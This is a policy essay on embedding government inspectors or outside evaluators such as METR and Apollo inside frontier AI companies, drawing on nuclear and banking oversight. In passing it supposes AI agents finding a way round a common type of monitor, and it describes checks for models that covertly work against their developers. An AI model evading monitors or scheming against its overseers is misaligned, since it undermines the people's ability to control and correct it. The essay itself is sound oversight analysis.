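The idea of stationing inspectors on site comes from the NRC. Charnock and colleagues and Khanna both want this for AI companies, and Schuett and colleagues raise the possibility. But none of them proposes the detailed operating limits that NRC resident inspectors check, so an inspector at an AI company would mostly have to judge the developer against its own promises.

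The law could still hold the company to those promises, as a British site licence does. This is the part of ONR's approach that fits AI best. Schuett and colleagues and Belfield both want developers to argue that their systems are safe, as British nuclear companies must. None of these schemes has an equivalent of ONR's power to require consent before a company restarts a reactor after routine maintenance. An AI version might require consent before a developer turned its agents back on after a long shutdown to repair their monitoring.

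Wills and the supporters of dedicated teams care most about wide discretion, a steady flow of private information and a team for each company, all of which resemble bank supervision. They also follow banking by starting with the company and then asking about its products.

None of the proposals adopts the NRC's graded consequences in full. Charnock and colleagues set a fixed route for reporting a serious or neglected problem, first to a senior employee, then to the board and eventually to the government, but no scale of penalties. Anthropic lists violations and possible sanctions but lets an agency choose which sanction to apply. The proposals omit the full system largely because the NRC's colour ratings depend on estimates of risk that AI researchers can't yet make.

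Detailed rules are nearly as unpopular, with a few exceptions. ControlAI, a campaign group, would let a regulator ban named dangerous abilities in any model. It would also require licences, including one for companies that build applications on an approved model. Those companies would get the licence automatically if they added no significant new abilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to meet federal standards, with government examinations and audits by accredited private firms. Even these proposals are much less detailed than a rule limiting how many hours an agent may run while its monitor is broken.

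Few proposals in the table combine required permission with continuous access. Of the three that would clearly require permission first, only Khanna's would also place staff inside the company. The other two concentrate on checks before training or release. Supervision would let officials intervene at any time but usually leaves the company free to proceed until they do. A government worried about both unsafe releases and unsafe internal use would probably need both permission and continuous access, as the nuclear regulators have.

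Wills, Schuett and Charnock have all worked with or published through GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, so their proposals in the table are not independent evidence for supervision. GovAI's researchers have also changed their emphasis. In 2023, GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* said that the right regime for the next generation of models might include licensing.

The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that AI executives welcome regulation as long as they design it, and quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in favour of a "lighter touch". Anthropic's framework gives this argument some support, since it would not place officials inside developers. Anthropic has separately promised to host outside evaluators, but it can withdraw that promise more easily than it could avoid a legal requirement.

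A supervisor could copy the form of the NRC's response without estimating any risks. For example, the law could give a developer 30 days to fix a serious finding. If it remained unfixed, the finding would go to the head of the agency, who would have to restrict the related work or publish a reason for not doing so. A deadline like this would have made it harder to leave Silicon Valley Bank's 31 warnings open, though it would not have shown how dangerous the bank's problems were. The agency would have to allow extensions for difficult repairs and publish how many it granted.

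Any of these proposals would need an act of Congress, because no company now has to accept a supervisor. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

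Congress may settle for less than embedded staff. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, covers transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and would override state laws on the same subjects. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that a court could strike down the bill's transparency duties and leave the override in place. One of the state laws at risk is Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a White House task force under Jay Clayton that is shaping the government's relationship with developers. For now, outsiders work inside these companies only with the companies' agreement.

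## Who should employ the people inside

A resident inspector is a civil servant who reports to other civil servants. The outsiders now working inside AI companies belong to non-profits and small research firms, and are there at the companies' invitation. Some writers want government staff to do the most sensitive parts of this work. Others want the government to give the outside organisations more power, or AI companies to inspect each other, as nuclear companies have done since the Three Mile Island accident.

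### The case for government staff

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, eight of them American, in fields such as aviation, medical devices, company accounts and the computer security of nuclear plants. For each, they asked who wrote the tests, who collected the evidence and who judged it. Public bodies did more of this work where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risk was poorly understood, a company's claims were expensive to check, or the evidence was sensitive. They also did more where a few firms dominated the market, because a government can certify every type of airliner but can't test every radio device on sale.

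Frontier AI has most of these features, although people disagree about how severe the risk is. Stein and colleagues therefore propose that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. If an evaluator finds a way to make a model help with a biological weapon, others could use the same method. Private auditors supervised by the government could check a company's management and security, and run tests that need only the access a customer has.

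Their study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Better evidence comes from an experiment they cite, which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when it was well above. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

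The auditors in the Gujarat experiment still worked for private firms. The experiment therefore supports taking the choice and payment of auditors away from the company being audited. A government could do that without employing the auditors itself.

Stein and colleagues also estimated how many auditors a public body would need by scaling the number in each industry to the size of the American generative AI market, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. This gave 1,250 to 2,000 auditors based on the roughly 40 people who audit the computer security of nuclear plants, 600 to 900 based on the 1,800 in aviation, and 100 to 200 based on the 1,200 in medical devices. They concluded that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds. The estimates vary too widely to settle the number, as they acknowledge, but even the lowest is a serious commitment for a government that has to compete with AI companies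 for staff.

A government employer has two advantages that a non-profit would struggle to match. Its inspectors can have a legal right to enter, so the company can't end a visit that goes badly. American law also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work, which should make companies somewhat more willing to show inspectors confidential information.

### The case for outside evaluators

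Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, would leave the work to the independent organisations already doing it, with government backing. A few of their people would be inside each company at all times. They would read its internal messages, sit in the cafeteria, look through its logs and ask executives for interviews. They could contact the government directly and would investigate incidents.

Leicht's first reason is that the government doesn't have the people. The National Security Agency can test models, and the government's AI testing centre has good staff, but he doubts that either could do this job soon. Outside organisations can hire faster. His second reason is that nobody knows which part of the US government will end up in charge of AI. If the Commerce Department built a team and the Treasury was then put in charge, the team's expertise might go to waste, while an outside organisation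 could work for whichever department was chosen.

He also thinks the companies' safety staff already know and trust these evaluators. If officials from the National Security Agency joined an internal message channel, he expects it would go quiet. He dislikes the idea of government officials taking part in private companies' daily work, as Communist Party officials do in China, and wants a layer of separation between government and companies.

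The shortage of people affects outside organisations too. Leicht thinks only METR is close to being able to do the whole job, and places Apollo Research, another group that tests models, some way behind. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If they succeed, they will all need the same few organisations.

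Trust between evaluators and staff can make evaluators less independent, which is why the NRC discourages its resident inspectors from socialising with plant employees. An evaluator who used to work with the company's head of safety may get franker answers from her but find it harder to report that her monitoring system doesn't work. Leicht accepts that evaluators could be captured, meaning they would come to serve the companies they watch. He thinks the danger is greatest now, while companies choose whether to let them in, and that evaluators could be tougher if the government required their presence.

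American government employees already work inside reactors, slaughterhouses and the largest banks without managing the business, which weakens the objection to placing officials inside AI companies. The important questions are which decisions the law keeps them out of and what it lets them see. Unlike reactor operators, AI companies hold records of what a great many people have typed to chatbots, and a law could put those records off limits to inspectors.

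Leicht's evaluators would have no power of their own. If they found something alarming, they would phone an official, who would phone the company. He concedes that governing like this is objectionable and may not be constitutional, but he doubts that Congress will pass anything better in time. The arrangement would work only while companies are afraid of the White House and the White House wants to act. He would later formalise it with written agreements, government contracts and eventually a law. Some evaluators might become federally funded research centres, which are private organisations that work mainly for the government under long contracts. Several of the laboratories that design nuclear weapons are run this way.

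### The case for peers from other companies

David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that AI companies should copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. He sits on the institute's advisory board. He separates two jobs that people call regulation. One is learning about new risks and spreading what works, which he thinks an industry can do for itself. The other is making binding rules and punishing companies that break them.

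American nuclear companies founded the institute in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, because they realised that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. For most of its history, the institute has sent a team to each plant roughly every two years for a visit of about two weeks. The team includes experienced operators and engineers on loan from other plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like. The institute then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

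The institute gives each grade to the company's chief executive but doesn't publish it. At a yearly meeting, the heads of the member companies learn how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurance company also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs the company money. The institute can't fine anyone or shut a reactor down.

The NRC works alongside this system without controlling it. Its staff can read the institute's reports on a plant, but they make their own findings before taking action. They normally keep the reports confidential, because plant staff are more likely to admit a weakness to an engineer from another plant if it won't become public. If a peer team discovers a fault that the law requires the company to report, the company must still tell the NRC. The NRC also accepts the institute's accreditation of training programmes as a way for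 companies to meet some of its training rules.

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, is the best-known test of whether peer pressure works. The company that owned it made changes only after the regulator closed the plant. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

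Victor makes the same point in a KPBS interview, *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* He says that almost every successful case of self-regulation had a government behind it that was ready to impose something worse, and he considers the lack of such a threat in Washington a serious problem for AI. He adds that nuclear power mostly faced risks from operating a known technology, while AI companies face risks from inventing a new one, and that other industries may be better models for the second kind of risk.

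Competition is probably a bigger obstacle. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own region, so an engineer from one could inspect another without helping a rival. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an engineer who spent two weeks reading a competitor's training code would learn some of its most valuable secrets. Victor expects that few firms will lend their best people, and suggests a permanent staff of well-paid engineers who care about AI safety. Such a body would be workable, though it would be a lot like METR, except that the companies would be in charge.

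Peer review also keeps its results from the public, and it missed the hole at Davis-Besse just as the NRC did. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all when its companies are competing for customers and investors. The best use for an industry body would be to pass warnings between companies, which is a narrower job than inspection. If one company discovers that its agents have found a way round a common type of monitor, the others need to know that week, and the company may tell them sooner than it would tell a regulator.

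### What the companies have allowed so far

Both visits before September depended on the company's goodwill. METR's single evaluator at Anthropic could find weaknesses in one system but couldn't judge the company as a whole. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI at first gave the investigators two days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. There were three investigators, two of them from METR. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the AI agents they used to read the records often missed important details or were wrong and overconfident. A larger team would have relied less on those agents over the same six days.

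On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". This was meant to let them check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. He says that evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman replied that giving independent evaluators this access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

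Amodei gave bank supervisors as his precedent, but they are officials, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. His essay does call on governments to require other frontier companies to make the same commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) listed embedded evaluators among five elements he thinks any good AI law should contain, along with risk assessments, audits, and limits on how fast companies let AI improve itself.

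In September, Apollo Research set out what would make such visits worthwhile. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue against testing only finished models. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the visits may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when it makes decisions.

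#### Anthropic's terms

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms, which was harder. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought a lot of control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money.

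Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction.

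Few organisations will get these terms. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started at this level by reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access later.

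#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has a separate task, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- **Apollo Research** will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding results.
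- **Transluce**, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help analyse them during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Goodfire's job is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's. The other three could find things that embarrass OpenAI, so their terms matter more. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to cut a finding merely because it is unflattering. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

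Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that her team ignored its monitor's alarms for a week. To publish this, Apollo would have to find the unanswered alarms in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm what she said. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal, but readers would have to guess how much it mattered.

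Critics said that this falls well short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they may meet, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages.

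Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, was one of three safety employees OpenAI fired before it announced the programme. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

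That reply is reasonable up to a point. An assessor with access to source code, training data and unreleased models can learn far more than outside testers could a year ago, and OpenAI offered that access voluntarily. But the critics are right about Altman's words. An employee can read the company's messages and talk to a colleague without asking permission.

### Next to a resident inspector

METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI have the most fully described terms, and they differ from a resident inspector's on nearly every point.

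| | NRC resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Why she can be there** | The law and the plant's licence | An agreement with the company | An agreement for four months |
| **Notice** | None, and staff may not announce her | Ongoing access to systems, so many checks need no appointment | Depends on the check, but the company arranges much of the access |
| **Access to staff** | Anyone at the plant, in private if they want | Works among staff, and METR has asked for private interviews | Approved staff, and others on request |
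| **Publication** | The NRC publishes its inspection reports and decides what to withhold | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes two reports, with redactions and limits on using conversations |
| **Who can order a stop** | Senior NRC officials | Only the company | Only the company |

The last row matters most in an emergency. Suppose an evaluator at either company discovers on a Friday evening that hundreds of agents are running without a monitor. She can tell the person responsible and then their manager. If they decide to wait until Monday, she can write about it in her next report. A resident inspector with an equally serious concern can call a superior whose agency can shut down the plant.

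A nuclear plant worker can report a danger privately in the resident inspector's office. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Few people would report their own manager that way. OpenAI could easily fix this by letting any employee speak to the assessors in private, as METR has proposed all developers do.

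The gap on publication is smaller than it seems, at least at Anthropic. Nuclear companies can also ask the NRC to keep commercial secrets out of public documents, but the NRC decides, whereas Anthropic decides for itself and METR can only object in public. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact sensitive information under a narrow definition and have the evaluator say whether each redaction affects the conclusions. An outside referee, such as a retired judge with a security clearance, could settle disagreements.

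Evaluators under the two agreements also have some advantages over a resident inspector. METR can choose what to test in far more detail than a resident can, and it is an expert in the subject, while most residents are generalists. It can also publish an argument about the company's overall risk, whereas an NRC inspection report mostly lists findings.

### Keeping the inspectors independent

An evaluator that depends on companies' invitations has a reason to soften its reports. If METR published a harsh report on one company, a rival developer might well choose a gentler evaluator. One remedy is the Gujarat method, under which developers would pay into a common fund and a public body would assign evaluators from an approved list. So few organisations are qualified that the assignments would hardly be random at first, but companies would no longer choose their own evaluators.

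Evaluators may also want to work for the companies they inspect. An AI company can pay a good researcher much more than a non-profit can, and a researcher who hopes for a job there may soften her findings without noticing. American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they have examined. The waiting period that Charnock and colleagues suggest for AI evaluators covers jobs with competitors, so it protects the company being evaluated. Protecting the public requires a ban on joining that company.

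A year out of work is a lot to ask of someone whose skills date quickly. An evaluator's employer could make the rule easier to accept by continuing to pay her for work on other subjects during that year, or could let her move straight to a university or government agency.

Rotating evaluators at an AI company would lose less useful knowledge than rotating inspectors at a reactor, because AI systems change so fast that much of what a departing evaluator knows would soon be out of date. A team of six could replace two people every six months. Each would stay for 18 months, and at least four would always have been there for six months or more, except during the week or two of each handover.

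Comparisons between companies are harder to arrange. Nuclear resident inspectors can spend time inspecting other plants, but AI developers would object strongly if someone who had just read Anthropic's code went to inspect OpenAI. METR has people working with both companies, so it could in principle compare them, but it has different access at each and must keep both companies' secrets.

An organisation with evaluators at several companies can make useful comparisons without moving people between them. Its evaluators could ask the same questions at every company, such as what share of agents' hours the monitors covered last month, how long staff took to answer a serious alarm, and how many planted faults they caught. Headquarters could then see, for example, that one company answers its alarms in an hour and another in three days, without seeing how either monitor works. A government agency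 responsible for every developer could require these figures from all of them, including companies that would never invite METR in.

Rules on jobs and postings do little about friendships. Safety researchers at AI companies and at the non-profits often know each other, and many have worked together. They tend to agree on which risks are serious, so a team drawn entirely from their circle might overlook the same things the company does. Each team should therefore include at least one person from outside that circle. A former bank examiner or nuclear inspector would understand less about the models, but would be quick to ask why nobody has written an explanation for an alarm that went off 40 times in a month.

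### Keeping the regulator independent

Government inspectors are only as independent as the agency that employs them, and President Trump has brought the NRC under much closer White House control since 2025. In February 2025 he gave his budget office oversight of the agency's rules, and in June he fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had been the NRC's chairman until that January. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump didn't accuse Hanson of any of these.

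Resident inspectors can still walk into any plant, and the conditions in each licence still bind the company. But the commissioners, who decide how many hours inspectors spend on inspection and how the NRC grades their findings, now know that a president can dismiss them over a decision he dislikes. Any effect on their votes is hard to detect from outside, because a commissioner who votes more cautiously for fear of losing her job won't say so.

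A new AI agency would probably face more of this pressure, because the president and several cabinet members want a say over AI, while only a few people in Washington care about a nuclear inspector's daily work. The government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department. Its staff have recently been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

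White House control could go wrong in two opposite ways. A president who wanted the industry to grow quickly could tell inspectors to leave a company alone. One who had quarrelled with a company could use them to read its executives' messages or delay its work on a safety pretext. The second danger is the best reason for Leicht's layer of separation. But under his plan the evaluators act when the White House asks them to, so a president could still send them into a company out of spite, or protect a favoured company by not asking.

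Copying the NRC's structure, with five commissioners and fixed terms, would therefore protect an AI agency less than it seemed to protect the NRC before 2025. Other safeguards don't depend on who holds those posts. Congress could require inspectors to publish their findings on fixed dates, so that withholding one would break the law. It could let outside evaluators publish without permission from the government or the company. It could also let states inspect developers alongside the federal agency, as they do with many banks, so that one set of inspectors would still be working if the other were ordered to stop. The FRONTIER Act would instead reduce the states' role if it overrode their laws on audits.

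Britain offers a more modest protection. Ministers can give ONR general directions but can't normally tell it how to decide a particular case. An AI law could include the same restriction and require the agency to publish any instruction it receives from the White House about a named company.
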